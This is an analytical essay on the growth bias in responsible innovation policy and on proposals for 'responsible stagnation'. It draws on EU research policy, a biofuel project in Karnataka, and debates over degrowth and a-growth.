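# "Responsible stagnation" and the growth bias of responsible innovation

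## How responsible innovation became tied to economic growth, 2009 to 2015

Responsible innovation (RI) is an approach to research policy whose supporters want scientists, firms and funders to consider how a new technology will affect society while they can still change the technology. It grew out of technology assessment, research ethics and the social study of science, and from about 2011 European and British funders began to build it into their programmes. The European Union's version is called responsible research and innovation (RRI). Most critics discussed here share RI's aims but object to a growth bias, the assumption that innovation is good because it raises economic output, so that less innovation counts as failure. That assumption makes it hard to see a decision not to innovate as responsible. Some critics have therefore argued for "responsible stagnation", which means deliberately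 slowing, redirecting or stopping a line of market innovation for good reasons.

### What the term covers

The most familiar definition of RRI comes from René von Schomberg, a philosopher who worked in the European Commission's research directorate. It describes RRI as "a transparent, interactive process" in which innovators and other members of society become responsive to one another. Together they consider whether the innovation process and "its marketable products" are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable, so that scientific advances can find a proper place in society. Fondazione Bassetti (2011), an Italian foundation that follows the field, transcribed an early version from a keynote address. That version used mutually "responsible", which von Schomberg soon changed to "responsive", but it already included the marketable products.

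The phrase presupposes a process that ends with something for sale, and it does not indicate what follows if the parties agree that there should be no product. But it is not a commitment to growth. In a paper that he marked as his own view and not the Commission's, von Schomberg wanted assessments of new technologies to go beyond their expected market benefits and risks.

British researchers defined RI without mentioning markets, as "care for the future through collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present". In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten added four dimensions. *Limits to responsible innovation* (de Hoop, Pols and Romijn, 2016), a study of an Indian biofuel project, explains these in plain terms.

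Anticipation means looking ahead for risks and public worries. *Responsible research and innovation*, by Stilgoe and Guston, describes how the Dutch authorities had to abandon a rollout of smart electricity meters because they noticed the privacy problem too late. Reflexivity means being aware of one's own assumptions and role. Stilgoe and Guston's counter-example is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists agreeing rules for early genetic engineering treated it as a question of health and safety and left out its political economy. Inclusion means bringing other people's knowledge and values into the work. At the Alzheimer's Society in Britain, for instance, some 200 carers and people with dementia help to set research priorities and sit on the panels that choose grants.

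Finally, responsiveness requires that all this change the course of the research. The University of Exeter's *Responsible innovation* describes a British climate engineering project whose team, working under an RI framework, decided against a planned field trial and opted for wider public engagement. So RI in its British form could stop research, at least at the scale of one experiment.

### The recovery programme

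Responsible innovation reached policymakers while they were looking for a way out of a slump. The EU's GDP fell by 4 per cent in 2009, and 23 million people were unemployed. The European Commission cited these figures early in *Europe 2020* (2010), its ten-year strategy for "smart, sustainable and inclusive growth". In October 2010, it set out one part of the strategy in *Europe 2020 Flagship Initiative Innovation Union* (2010). Officials asked how Europe would create growth and jobs, and how it would cope with climate change, scarce resources and an ageing population, and concluded that "the only answer is innovation".

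Innovation Union also aims to raise spending on research and development (R&D) to 3 per cent of GDP by 2020. *Innovation for a steady state* (de Saille and Medvecky, 2016), the paper that makes the fullest case for responsible stagnation, misreports this as a target of 3 per cent growth in GDP. According to *More Research for Europe* (European Commission, 2002), the R&D target dates from a summit in Barcelona that year, where heads of government agreed to raise R&D spending from 1.9 per cent of GDP towards 3 per cent by 2010. *Limits to 3% R&D Target* (Mazzucato and Lazonick, 2010) found that only Finland and Sweden were above 3 per cent in 2010.

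The slip matters because de Saille and Medvecky infer from it that under EU policy an innovation must add to GDP to count as responsible. A spending target does not support that inference. Money spent on a project counts towards the 3 per cent whether or not the result ever sells, and because the target is a share of GDP, the ratio rises if the economy shrinks while research budgets hold steady. The Commission conceded in *Europe 2020* that the target measures input rather than impact.

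Their broader point still holds, though in a weaker form. The Commission justified the spending by its expected return, citing an estimate that reaching 3 per cent by 2020 could create 3.7 million jobs and add close to €800 billion to annual GDP by 2025. Growth was a main reason for the programme, but not a requirement for each project.

RRI came into this programme for a different reason. European officials remembered the public's rejection of genetically modified crops and did not want to be surprised like that again. *Responsible Research and Innovation* (Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe, 2012) dates the first public statements to May 2011, when Octavi Quintana, a senior research official at the Commission, asked a Brussels workshop to help define the term. Quintana's stated reason was that involving civil society very early would prevent misunderstanding and difficulty later.

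By 2012 there was also an economic argument for responsible research and innovation (RRI). The European research commissioner, Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, gave RRI its first high-level backing in a speech that began with the need to overcome the economic crisis and presented research and innovation as a source of prosperity. That July another Commission official spoke on a panel in Dublin about whether RRI could speed up Europe's economic renewal. When Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding programme, started in 2014, RRI was one of its cross-cutting themes.

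Owen and colleagues, who took part in some of these discussions, thought supporting growth policy was only one of several motives for RRI. Some officials wanted it to help deliver Horizon 2020's goals. Others may have been protecting the budget of the Commission's Science in Society programme, and others seem to have wanted the public to have real influence over the purposes of research. Growth also entered the theory through von Schomberg, who needed a standard for the "right impacts" of innovation and took it from the EU's founding texts. These list growth, jobs and competitiveness beside environmental quality and sustainable development. Owen and colleagues pointed out that some of these aims will conflict directly with others, and that the list does not rank them.

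Responsible innovation entered British research mainly through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder that adopted a version of the four dimensions under the initials AREA: anticipation, reflection, engagement and action. De Saille and Medvecky describe this as part of the council's deliberate move from only funding research to shaping it. They also point out that a research council can put conditions on a grant but has no power over how manufacturers, marketers and regulators behave once the technology leaves the laboratory. Responsibility therefore fell on scientists at the start of the process, while businesses later in the process carried on as before.

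The timing probably helped the term spread. Nerlich (2014), writing on a University of Nottingham blog, observed that buzzwords are especially powerful in a crisis, when they seem to offer a way out, and that RI had emerged during one.

### Four assumptions about innovation

By the mid-2010s, researchers had examined the meaning of "responsible" much more than the meaning of "innovation". The Dutch philosophers Blok and Lemmens (2015) tried to correct this in *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation*. They found that writers on RI took four things for granted.

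One assumption is that innovation is technological. The word once covered novelty of any kind, and Blok and Lemmens, following the historian Benoît Godin, link its narrowing partly to patent law, which protects devices but not changes in habits or institutions. In their example from farming, genetic engineering fits the existing research system and attracts investment, while agro-ecological methods, which change how a whole farm works, get less attention because it is hard to build a business model on them.

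Innovation is also usually seen as economic. Blok and Lemmens note that RRI's advocates defended public investment in it mainly by pointing to jobs and growth. They quote the Lund Declaration of 2009, a statement on European research priorities, whose signatories called meeting society's "grand challenges" a prerequisite for continued economic growth. RI is supposed to balance people, planet and profit. Blok and Lemmens doubt that anyone can do this while the growth imperative remains, because some philosophers blame that imperative for environmental destruction and depleted resources. They pose this doubt as a question and offer no evidence of their own on whether an economy can have both growth and sustainability.

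They also dispute the belief that innovation is inherently good. They cite the economist Joseph Schumpeter's account of "creative destruction", in which new products and methods wipe out old ones along with the skills and capital invested in them. They add the Jevons paradox, in which using energy more efficiently tends to increase the total amount that people consume. The criticism is fair to much of the policy literature but less so to von Schomberg, whom they cite for the assumption. According to Fondazione Bassetti's review of his report, he implicitly criticises the idea that innovation is good in itself and a reliable source of jobs and well-being.

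The remaining assumption is symmetry between those who act and those affected by the action. Mutual responsiveness works only if each side can hear the other and take up its point of view. But firms make money from knowing things that others do not, so they have a reason to withhold some information from the public. Investors, who alone bear the financial risk, will want to make the final decision, and future generations cannot be consulted.

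The economic assumption and the belief in innovation's inherent goodness together produce the growth bias. If innovation is worth having for its economic returns, and is always worth having, any reduction in it is a loss. Blok and Lemmens concluded that adding ethics and consultation would not repair this concept of innovation, and they wanted researchers to look at innovation outside technology and markets, including free and open-source production. Their evidence is mostly the wording of funding calls and policy papers, with von Schomberg's writings prominent among them. This is good evidence of how people justified RI, but much weaker evidence of what researchers did with their grants.

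### Irresponsible stagnation, and the empty quadrant

The physicist Richard Jones gave a reason to fear a slowdown in innovation that does not rest on GDP, so exposing the growth bias does not answer it. He presented it in a 2014 lecture at University College London, published on his blog, Soft Machines, as *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*. Jones was responding to the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who had argued in *Enough* that some new technologies are too powerful and that people should renounce them. Jones thought this too optimistic. He argued that humanity depends on technology for its existence but cannot go on depending on the technology it now has. It must therefore develop replacements, and failing to do so is irresponsible.

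Jones's chief example is the Haber-Bosch process, which fixes nitrogen from the air to make fertiliser. German chemists developed it a century ago, and it uses large amounts of fossil energy. Jones cites estimates by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil that between 1900 and 1990 the world's cultivated area grew by 30 per cent while energy inputs to farming grew more than eightyfold. In some cases the yield per hectare rose nearly tenfold. Growing a tonne of English winter wheat now typically takes about 20 kg of fixed nitrogen, and producing that nitrogen takes about 13 kg of oil. Smil estimates that more than half the world's population would starve without the process. But fossil fuels, which supplied about 86 per cent of the world's energy when Jones spoke, are also heating the planet, so giving up the fertiliser and continuing to burn the fuels would both be disastrous.

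This is a strong argument for some innovation, but Jones does not extend it to all innovation. He counts the payday lender Wonga, with its fully automated online loans, among his examples of debatable innovation, and the argument about nitrogen does not support it. He also does not trust the market to produce what is needed. He thinks free markets are good at steady small improvements and poor at large leaps, and he blames the liberalisation of energy markets for a worldwide collapse in energy research. A reader could therefore accept everything in Soft Machines about Haber-Bosch and still want to halt particular products, but could not consistently hold a general preference for standing still.

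David Guston, the American political scientist who edited the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, put these possibilities into a two-by-two matrix in a 2015 editorial. Innovation increases from left to right and responsibility from bottom to top. RI is at the top right, and Guston points to the journal's papers for its content. Irresponsible innovation is at the bottom right, where he places the old complaint that societies spend heavily on trivial novelties while neglecting serious problems. Irresponsible stagnation, a harmful failure to innovate or invest, is at the bottom left. Guston's large-scale example is the Great Recession after 2008, when, as he saw it, political and economic prejudice kept governments from making the public investments that would have eased unemployment. His small-scale example is a company that hoards patents to sue other firms and never makes anything.

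Guston offers an argument for the remaining corner, responsible stagnation, at the top left, but no example of it. The argument is that innovation helped push humanity past the planet's limits and the drive for growth compels more of it, so people need to find out how to get what they want without depending on innovation or growth. Guston thought RI's supporters should take this "quite seriously". He reasoned that innovation is not good in itself, which is why it needs an adjective like "responsible", and that the answers to planetary problems need not all be technological.

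He then raised the objection that a society redesigning its economy to end its reliance on growth, from households to world trade, would need new knowledge and new social and technical arrangements at every step. The route to responsible stagnation would therefore itself consist of innovation, and RI might even steer society along it.

The objection is decisive against anyone who wants all invention to stop, but it has little force against a narrower proposal to stop one line of products. Guston's reply counts new institutions and new knowledge as "innovation", and people can keep producing those after giving up a fuel or a machine. De Saille and Medvecky read the reply this way a year later and took it as a reason to separate creative problem-solving from bringing new goods to market.

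## The biofuel study that made not innovating a possible outcome, 2013 to 2016

Guston described responsible stagnation without giving an example of a product that people would be right to give up. A possible example came from Hassan, a district of Karnataka in southern India, where a university was trying to get small farmers to supply seeds for biodiesel. Evelien de Hoop, then a doctoral student at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, went to see how the project was going for farmers and researchers. In *Limits to responsible innovation*, she, the philosopher Auke Pols and the development researcher Henny Romijn used the case to ask when RI fails despite a serious attempt at it. They were less afraid of RI failing outright than of it losing its substance, so that companies could use it to make irresponsible products look respectable.

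De Hoop worked in the villages for six months, from October 2013 to March 2014. She met about 200 people and regularly visited around 15 farming families, often harvesting oilseeds with them while they talked. She also went along when project staff first visited a village, held 14 semi-structured interviews with researchers and politicians, and observed two stakeholder meetings in Bangalore and Delhi. She said little about her own observations during the fieldwork, to avoid steering people's answers, and discussed them more fully on a return visit in October 2015. These methods are good for finding out what farmers think of a project when its staff are not listening, but poor for counting, and the paper gives no figures for how many farmers planted trees or sold seeds.

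### A careful project

In the early 2000s investors had high hopes for jatropha, a shrub whose inedible seeds yield oil. But harvests were disappointing, even where growers supplied plenty of water and fertiliser. Companies abandoned their contracts with small farmers, and some plantations took over land that poor people had been using.

The staff of the Hassan Bio-Fuel Park, which the University of Agricultural Sciences Bangalore runs with some state funding, wanted to avoid all this. They gave farmers free seedlings of five to seven species and advised them to plant only in backyards and along field edges, where the trees would not displace crops. They said the trees would need no inputs after the first year. In each village they tried to form a "biofuel association", whose members would collect the seeds and sell them directly to the Park.

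De Hoop and colleagues called the project RI because they found the four dimensions of RI in the way it worked, though its staff never used the term. The coordinator had tried to protect farmers' main source of income and had approached possible buyers, including Bharat Petroleum, Bangalore's bus company and Boeing. Events at the research station always left time for farmers' comments. When farmers complained about a machine for pressing oil from pongamia tree seeds, the researchers designed a sturdier one.

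The label fits fairly well, but less well for reflexivity, where much of the evidence concerns farmers explaining their own choices. The researchers changed the press when farmers complained about it, but did not reconsider whether the farmers wanted to produce oil.

### What happened in the fields

Most farmers were willing to take a few saplings. But the edges of their fields already held timber and fruit trees, and bushes used for firewood and grazing, which they would have had to give up to grow 20 or 30 biofuel trees. Most of the saplings also died for lack of water. In dry spells some households did not have enough for themselves, so farmers would not water the trees, and only those beside irrigated land survived. The researchers admitted that they could not solve these problems and put more effort into persuading farmers of the benefits.

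Older oilseed trees were disappearing too. One farmer collected about 100 kilos of seed a year from pongamia trees that his father had planted, and found it hard work. He planned to sell the trunks to brick-makers and plant silver oak, a timber tree that needs no maintenance and sells well after ten years. Rising daily wages also made seed collecting less attractive. Local traders estimated that the oilseed trade had shrunk to a quarter of what it had been ten years earlier.

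*Adoption constraints for small-scale agroforestry-based biofuel systems in India* (Dalemans, Muys and Maertens, 2018) reports a later survey of 390 farm households in 36 villages of the district, carried out in August and September 2015. Sixty per cent of the households grew at least one of the five main oilseed species, but only 13 per cent had collected any seeds in the past year. Even among households with mature trees, fewer than a third collected seeds. The programme's training sessions made farmers who had no trees more likely to plant some, but did not increase seed collection. Dalemans and colleagues concluded that the programme succeeded in agroforestry (growing trees among crops) but failed in biofuel.

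The survey also casts some doubt on the reported decline. Going by what households remembered, the share collecting seeds had risen from 6 to 13 per cent since the programme began in 2007. The traders could still be right, because they were estimating volume and most collectors gathered less than 100 kilos a year. De Hoop and colleagues also state that the Park had bought up many of the local seeds, leaving fewer for distant soap-makers. But only one of the 50 collecting households in the survey sold directly to the programme, so unless the Park bought mainly from traders, its effect on the soap trade was probably small.

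### From field edges to plantations

The Park did little harm in the villages. It had a larger effect on Karnataka's biofuel policy, which its researchers helped write. The policy allows projects like the one in Hassan but mainly promotes large plantations, partly on government land that farmers use for other purposes. It does not require the consultation and foresight that the coordinator valued.

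De Hoop heard that policymakers justified this by reasoning that Hassan had shown biodiesel could benefit people and the environment. They argued that the state needed plantations to produce enough of it to meet its targets for blending biodiesel with fossil diesel. When she questioned the Park's researchers, they tended to defend the policy. They thought biofuel needed as much promotion as possible, and that policymakers would take an interest only if the text appealed to big business.

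When the state issued the policy in 2009, nobody could yet have known how much oil the seedlings would produce, which makes the reasoning look even weaker. The programme had started two years earlier, and according to Dalemans and colleagues the trees take between three years (jatropha) and nine years (mahua) to yield seeds.

Even a successful trial on field edges would not have justified plantations. De Hoop and colleagues argue that using a technology on a new scale or in a new place means partly reinventing it, so people have to scrutinize it again. De Hoop and Arora (2020) found that India's national biodiesel policy, also from 2009, mistakenly treats expansion as straightforward and leaves out landless workers and others with little power.

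### Six barriers that can keep a failing project going

The 2016 paper presents six barriers to RI and raises the question of what makes an irresponsible project likely to continue. It does not answer that question separately for each barrier, but the events in Hassan suggest an answer for each one.

The shortage of water and free space was a material limit, but people easily treat such limits as technical problems and continue the project while they look for another technology to solve them. De Hoop and colleagues warn that anyone who does this without putting the new technology through the same process is no longer doing RI. In an event report by CIFOR, a forestry research centre, a speaker named Sharma counted Hassan among recent successes, with 1.5 million seedlings growing in thousands of backyards, but thought that this kind of planting would need new drought-tolerant trees that fruit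 early. Romijn, Pols and de Hoop, introducing a collection of articles on biofuels, describe the same habit on a larger scale, with proponents taking the industry's troubles as a further reason to keep investing.

Exnovation means giving up an existing practice or technology to make room for a new one. In Hassan, this meant giving up fruit, fodder, firewood and timber, as well as the security of growing many different things. De Hoop and colleagues think some sacrifices are so great that they always outweigh the reasons for innovating, and they mention the objection to making fuel from food crops while people go hungry. A project can continue despite large losses if nobody counts them. The seedlings were free and the field edges looked like spare land, so farmers seemed to lose nothing by taking part. One study had predicted that the programme could raise farmers' incomes significantly, but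 Dalemans and colleagues point out that it ignored what land, labour and capital could earn elsewhere. In their own survey, 38 per cent of households unwilling to plant gave competing demands on their land, labour or water as a reason.

Unequal power discouraged people from objecting. The researchers decided what form the project would take, and farmers depended on them for seedlings, knowledge and money. Within the villages, the project's opponents were mostly the less powerful farmers, who did not want to fall out with influential neighbours over a few trees. The project mainly strengthened those who already ran village politics. De Hoop and colleagues doubt that removing such inequalities is easy or always desirable, but they see little hope for RI where one party is strong enough to push an innovation through alone.

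Strategic behaviour probably did most to keep the Park going. Some farmers joined because they were paid to plant, and others for the prestige of knowing researchers. Villagers wanted an oil press because they were curious and proud to own a new machine, but they did not use it to make oil for themselves. In one village they ran it when staff brought visitors. The researchers needed public money for the project and their own salaries, so they gave policymakers a glowing account, and selected farmers testified at public meetings that they had benefited. Because everyone had a sensible reason to sound enthusiastic, a project few farmers needed appeared to be in demand.

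The survey supports this explanation. Ten of the 36 villages had a press, and only one household in the sample had used one. Some of the presses may have been new, since an environmental policy institute reported in January 2015 that organisers had introduced machines in 20 Hassan villages (IISD, 2015). But about half of the seed-collecting households in villages with a press did not know it was there.

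Farmers wanted several sources of income, while the researchers mainly wanted to start biodiesel production, although they also hoped to raise incomes. Planting a few saplings suited both groups, so their conflict appeared only when the researchers tried to expand. A small project can therefore continue for years under an agreement that would fail at the intended scale. More consultation may not help. De Hoop and colleagues cite Vincent Blok's "stakeholder paradox": a decision becomes more legitimate as more affected people take part, but they are then less likely to agree.

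The remaining barrier is unclear responsibility. The researchers said they were defending small farmers, but they helped produce a policy that went against many of those farmers' interests, and politicians then adopted it. De Hoop and colleagues think it would ask too much to hold the researchers responsible for the consequences. But if nobody holds them responsible, there may be a "responsibility gap", for which they cite Tempels and Van den Belt (2016). With such a gap, no one in particular has the job of calling a halt.

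### "Or not innovating at all"

The argument for a stopping option follows from these barriers. Responsiveness requires people to act on what they learn about an innovation. They can often do so by changing the design, but sometimes they cannot remove the material limits, exnovation costs too much, and the parties cannot reach a compromise. If the process must still end in some version of the product, nobody can act on what they have learned, and an irresponsible product is labelled responsible. On this argument, RI therefore has to be about "innovating responsibly – or not innovating at all".

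The slogan is broader than the conclusion. In Hassan, not innovating would mean giving up the attempt to make biodiesel for blending with fossil diesel, not cutting down the trees. De Hoop and colleagues want people to examine the effects of stopping as carefully as the effects of continuing.

The general argument is sound, but it is less clear that the Park should have closed. According to the paper, the Park did no serious harm to people or the environment. Dalemans and colleagues, who found little tree cutting, see the growing stock of trees as a low-risk reserve that farmers could use if seed prices improved. Redesign was another possibility, and *Redesigning oilseed tree biofuel systems in India* (Dalemans, Muys and colleagues, 2018) reports a choice experiment on which ways of growing and selling the seeds small farmers would prefer. The case for stopping is stronger for plantations,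 because people can lose their land to them. But de Hoop did not do her fieldwork on plantations, and the paper's evidence of that harm comes from other studies.

RI's theorists did consider the possibility of not innovating. In March 2014, while de Hoop was finishing her fieldwork, 24 academics from Britain and the Brazilian state of São Paulo met at the University of Campinas. *Responsible innovation across borders*, their report on the meeting, contains the sentence "In some cases it may be preferable not to innovate", followed by the alternative of innovating in ways that challenge Western ideas of development. Its authors included Macnaghten, Owen and Stilgoe, who had devised the four dimensions.

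Macnaghten and colleagues also gave the example of Brazil's sugar-cane ethanol, which many people regard as a model of sustainable innovation. They pointed to the working conditions of the cane cutters, and to government support for biofuel that tied transport more closely to the car and made it harder to promote other ways of getting around cities. Some participants doubted that innovation is always the best stimulus for an economy, and the report mentions alternatives to growth as a means of development.

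De Hoop and colleagues acknowledge this workshop report, add a detailed case, and argue that the problem is not limited to poorer countries. Their more defensible complaint is that RI had no theory of how deciding to stop could become as valid an outcome as deciding to continue. Neither the one sentence in the workshop report nor the cancelled field trial in British climate engineering provides such a theory.

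In their own paper, they write that a social scientist who oversees an RI process should safeguard the process and reflect on it, but should not recommend abandoning the innovation, even when he or she thinks that would be right. This restraint is reasonable, because an overseer who campaigns for one result will lose the trust of those who want another. But in Hassan the researchers had salaries to protect, the leading farmers had status to gain, and the opponents kept quiet, so it is hard to see who would propose stopping if the overseer may not.

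De Hoop and colleagues also leave open what should happen when people cannot agree, and offer their slogan as a starting point for thinking about it. They do not say who should decide in that case, or whether the project should continue or stop by default. If a project continues until everyone agrees to end it, those who profit from it can keep it going, but if it needs everyone's consent to continue, a single objector can stop something that most people want.

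### Growth in the closing paragraph

De Hoop and colleagues discuss economic growth only at the end, where they offer "another reason to consider not innovating". They write that innovation in the EU takes place within a way of thinking that assumes "innovation in general is good for economic growth and societal welfare". Other scholars have challenged that way of thinking, and reflexivity requires people to take the challenge seriously. Doing so may sometimes lead them to prefer responsible stagnation, a phrase the paper takes from de Saille and Medvecky.

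This modest claim follows from RI's own standards, because people who may question a product but not the belief that more products are better have not fully examined their assumptions. But the support for it comes from the works that de Hoop and colleagues cite, not from Hassan. They did not measure growth or ask whether Karnataka would be better off without it, and the paragraph is about Europe.

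The fieldwork suggests that the project survived mainly because policymakers had blending targets to meet and researchers had to secure their funding, rather than because of growth. The farmers neglected the oilseeds largely because timber and daily wages paid better, so they were not rejecting economic gain either.

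## The case for responsible stagnation and the objections to it, 2016 to the present

De Saille and Medvecky's 2016 paper is entirely about the growth argument. They begin by distinguishing two senses of "innovation". The wide sense covers anything new that people take up in public life and that changes existing arrangements. Civil partnerships for same-sex couples in British law are an example. The narrow sense, usual in economics and business studies, covers only bringing new goods and services to market.

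Stagnation in the wide sense is hardly possible, because people will always think of new things and share them. "Responsible stagnation" is therefore meaningful only in the narrow sense. Economists also use "stagnation" to mean a long period of slow growth. De Saille and Medvecky ask whether a society can stop some products for good reasons without causing such a period.

De Saille and Medvecky then argue that if an innovation has to raise GDP to count as responsible, a practice that is fair, sustainable and popular but lowers GDP becomes irresponsible by definition. Their example is Freecycle, an online network of local groups whose members give away things they no longer need. Suppose someone gives away a sofa, and the person who takes it would otherwise have bought a new one for €500. One household has a sofa, the other has more room, and no factory has used timber and foam to make a new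 one. Statisticians record €500 less in sales and nothing for the gift. Freecycle is too small to affect national figures, but they point out that this could change if giving things away became as common as recycling.

The example shows that GDP is a bad test of a single innovation, but EU policy did not apply that test. The calculation is also incomplete, because the new owner of the sofa still has the €500. *Environment versus growth*, by the environmental economist Jeroen van den Bergh (2010), warns that people who cut one kind of consumption tend to spend the money on another, or save it for someone else to borrow. If the sofa's new owner spends the €500 on a flight, GDP recovers and the environment may be worse off.

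### Steady states, degrowth and a-growth

De Saille and Medvecky look for an economics that could accommodate such practices, starting with the mainstream. In 1956 the American economist Robert Solow published what became the standard model of long-run growth. In this model, each worker has capital k and produces output f(k). If people save a share s of output, each worker gains s·f(k) in new capital a year. Wear and tear, at a rate δ, and a growing workforce, at a rate n, reduce capital per worker by (n + δ)k a year. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before, so capital per worker eventually reaches a steady state where the gains only cover the losses, s·f(k) = (n + δ)k. Saving more cannot keep output per worker rising indefinitely.

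De Saille and Medvecky cite Solow's model to show that the idea of limits to growth is neither radical nor new. The model is weak support for this because it leaves out forests, fuels and pollution, and it allows output per worker to keep rising as long as technology improves. They write that new technology brings diminishing returns at this point, but in the model the diminishing returns come from adding capital. If anything, the model explains why governments of rich countries expect so much from innovation.

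The steady-state economy of the ecological economist Herman Daly is a different idea, and it does rest on physical limits. Daly (1974), in *The Economics of the Steady State*, defined it as a constant population and a constant stock of goods, both kept at a chosen level with as little "throughput" as possible. Throughput is the flow of materials and energy that begins with extraction and ends as waste. Daly treated it as the cost of economic life, and the services that people get from their goods as the benefit. Progress then means raising this ratio:

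service ÷ throughput = (service ÷ stock) × (stock ÷ throughput)

Making a sofa last twice as long halves the throughput needed to replace it, and moving one from a garage to a living room gets more service from the same stock. By this measure, Freecycle is progress regardless of its effect on sales. Daly also wrote that a steady state does not imply "static technology", and wanted inventors to concentrate on saving resources. He proposed more drastic institutions: auctioned quotas for extracting resources, minimum and maximum incomes, and tradable licences to have children. He called them speculative and thought they might contain terrible mistakes.

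Supporters of degrowth want a planned reduction of production and consumption, usually in rich countries. Kallis (2011), one of its main advocates, starts from the premise that limits on resources and carbon emissions make further growth unsustainable, and asks how societies can shrink without a catastrophe. Van den Bergh found five meanings of "degrowth", including falling GDP, shorter working hours and a break with capitalism. He objected that a smaller economy can still pollute heavily if firms in a slump turn to cheaper, dirtier methods. He added that even halving the economy would only halve the damage, while industrial countries may have to cut carbon emissions by 80 per cent. Kallis (2017) replied that writers on degrowth do not mean a fall in GDP as such.

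Van den Bergh instead proposed "a-growth", pursuing social and environmental aims while staying indifferent to whether GDP rises or falls. He regards GDP as an estimate of the costs of market activity rather than its benefits, and as a poor guide to welfare because it leaves out unpaid work, environmental damage and the distribution of income. He therefore argues that governments should put a hard limit on pollution, make prices reflect environmental harm, and let the economy adjust. The dirtiest industries would probably shrink and cleaner ones grow, without anyone having to plan total output.

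A-growth fits the case for responsible stagnation best, although de Saille and Medvecky put "steady state" in their title. They want to halt particular products for particular reasons, and they admit that the effect on the whole economy is exceedingly hard to predict. A steady state would require people to agree on how many people and goods there should be, and degrowth would require them to decide that the economy is too large. Under a-growth, they can judge a product by its effects on society and the environment without settling either question.

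### Five examples of stopping

De Saille and Medvecky offer four examples from science and one from business. In the early 1970s biologists agreed to halt research for about a year on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. At Asilomar in 1975 they met lawyers, journalists and policymakers to settle the conditions for resuming it. Research resumed once they had rules, and an industry later grew out of it. De Saille and Medvecky quote one of the organisers, who thought publicly funded scientists had to hold this discussion early, because once companies had entered the field it would "simply be too late". If so, an established industry would be harder to slow in the same way.

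The near-worldwide ban on human reproductive cloning has lasted much longer. It survived the announcement of Dolly the sheep in 1997, which showed that cloning a mammal was possible. The scientists who had made Dolly called cloning people "repugnant". By separating that use from the others, they helped research on cloned livestock and embryonic stem cells continue. The ban is the clearest case of people deciding for good not to develop something. It was also a relatively easy decision, since no industry yet depended on cloning people.

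The third example is the EU's law on animal experiments, which rests on the "3Rs": replacing animals, reducing their number and refining procedures to cause less suffering. De Saille and Medvecky call this "controlled degrowth". The law is *Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2010), which replaced Directive 86/609/EEC of 1986, but they cite it as Directive 86/809/EEC, adopted in 2012. The 2012 date may come from the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law, which Understanding Animal Research's *European Directive 2010/63* gives as 10 November 2012.

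The European Parliament's *Protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2010), a summary of the EU directive, lists two aims: protecting animals better and letting research keep its key role in fighting disease. Animal use has fallen modestly so far. According to the European Animal Research Association's *The 2023 EU figures on the number of animals used in research*, scientists in the EU and Norway used 7,974,226 animals in 2023, 4.9 per cent fewer than in 2022. A one-year fall does not show how much the directive contributed, and animal research has not stagnated, since it still uses almost eight million animals a year.

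De Saille and Medvecky concede that accounts differ on whether the team behind SPICE, the British climate engineering project, cancelled its field trial because of public unease or a conflict over patents. If it was the patents, SPICE is poor evidence of responsibility. But the project also had a useful procedure called a "stage gate", a scheduled pause at which people had to consider whether to go on at all. De Hoop and colleagues left open whether a disputed project should continue or stop by default, and a stage gate puts the burden of justification on those who want to continue.

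The business example is Patagonia, an American maker of outdoor clothing. It is a benefit corporation, a legal form that Maryland introduced in 2010. Investors cannot sue managers who accept lower returns for ethical reasons, but they can sue managers who neglect the company's social purpose. Patagonia phased out conventional cotton over two years, raised prices slightly, and accepted a smaller product range and lower profit margins. On Black Friday in 2011, it ran newspaper advertisements that described the environmental impact of one of its most popular jackets and urged people not to buy what they did not need.

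De Saille and Medvecky report that Patagonia's profits nevertheless grew and that the company was worth more than $700 million. They present this as good news because it suggests that a firm can put social aims first and still prosper. But it is odd evidence for stagnation of any kind, since Patagonia was developing new materials, such as a plant-based substitute for the neoprene in wetsuits, and selling them at a profit. As they acknowledge, Patagonia also had customers who cared about the environment, which gave it a freedom that firms in other industries may lack.

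These cases support the narrow claim that people can stop or limit one line of work for good reasons while the rest of the field carries on. They are almost no evidence about a whole economy, because when one line of research stops, money and researchers move to another, and total output need not fall. De Saille and Medvecky also hope to shrink "over-productive" sectors, where workers, suppliers and governments depend on the income, but none of their five cases involves such a sector. They call the cases preliminary and propose them for further study.

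### The 2020 book and the end of Horizon 2020

In 2020 de Saille, Medvecky and five colleagues published *Responsibility Beyond Growth*. They called their group the Fourth Quadrant Research Network, after the quadrant that responsible stagnation occupies in Guston's matrix. The book openly adopts a-growth and widens the idea of responsible stagnation. Medvecky's chapter, *Putting Responsibility Centre Stage*, recommends slower reasoning and an ethics of care, which starts from people's dependence on one another. Other chapters cover the failings of markets, innovation for social needs, and firms that find it hard to act well because of their shareholders. The book's *Conclusion* (2020) concedes that it may not have offered the truly radical change that many people, including many of its writers, would like.

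Ruth Falkenberg, who reviewed the book for *Science & Technology Studies*, thought it lacked an account of the economy that could sustain all this, and was surprised to find so little about degrowth. She also suspected an inconsistency, because the book considers a reduction in material consumption necessary but is indifferent to growth. If growth always brings more environmental damage, the economy will have to shrink, and indifference is not enough.

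A defender of a-growth can answer the last point. Van den Bergh agrees that GDP and material use have risen together, but he puts this down partly to weak regulation, and thinks nobody can know what strict limits would do until governments have tried them. A government could cap material use directly and remain indifferent to GDP. This is inconsistent only for someone already certain that output cannot grow under such a cap. Falkenberg's complaint about the missing economics is harder to answer, because a country whose output did fall would still have to pay pensions and service its debts.

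Members of the network tried to supply a practical test the following year. In *An RRI for the present moment*, Albertson, de Saille and colleagues (2021) propose "well-up" innovation, in contrast to the belief that wealth trickles down from the rich. They take the principle from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequality is just only if it most benefits the least advantaged. Assessors would compare an innovation with other uses of the same resources. They would also ask what the most vulnerable people would lose and gain from it, and whether it would give them more control over their lives. Albertson and colleagues give the example of Covid-19 vaccination, where many countries put elderly people and health workers ahead of the rich.

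The test is clearer than anything in the 2016 paper, but it is mostly about who benefits. Vaccination is an example of distributing a new product fairly, and the vaccines were valuable because companies had developed them so fast. An innovation could pass the test and add a great deal to GDP. Albertson and colleagues accept this. They want RI to keep working in countries where growth is slow or has stopped, not to oppose growth.

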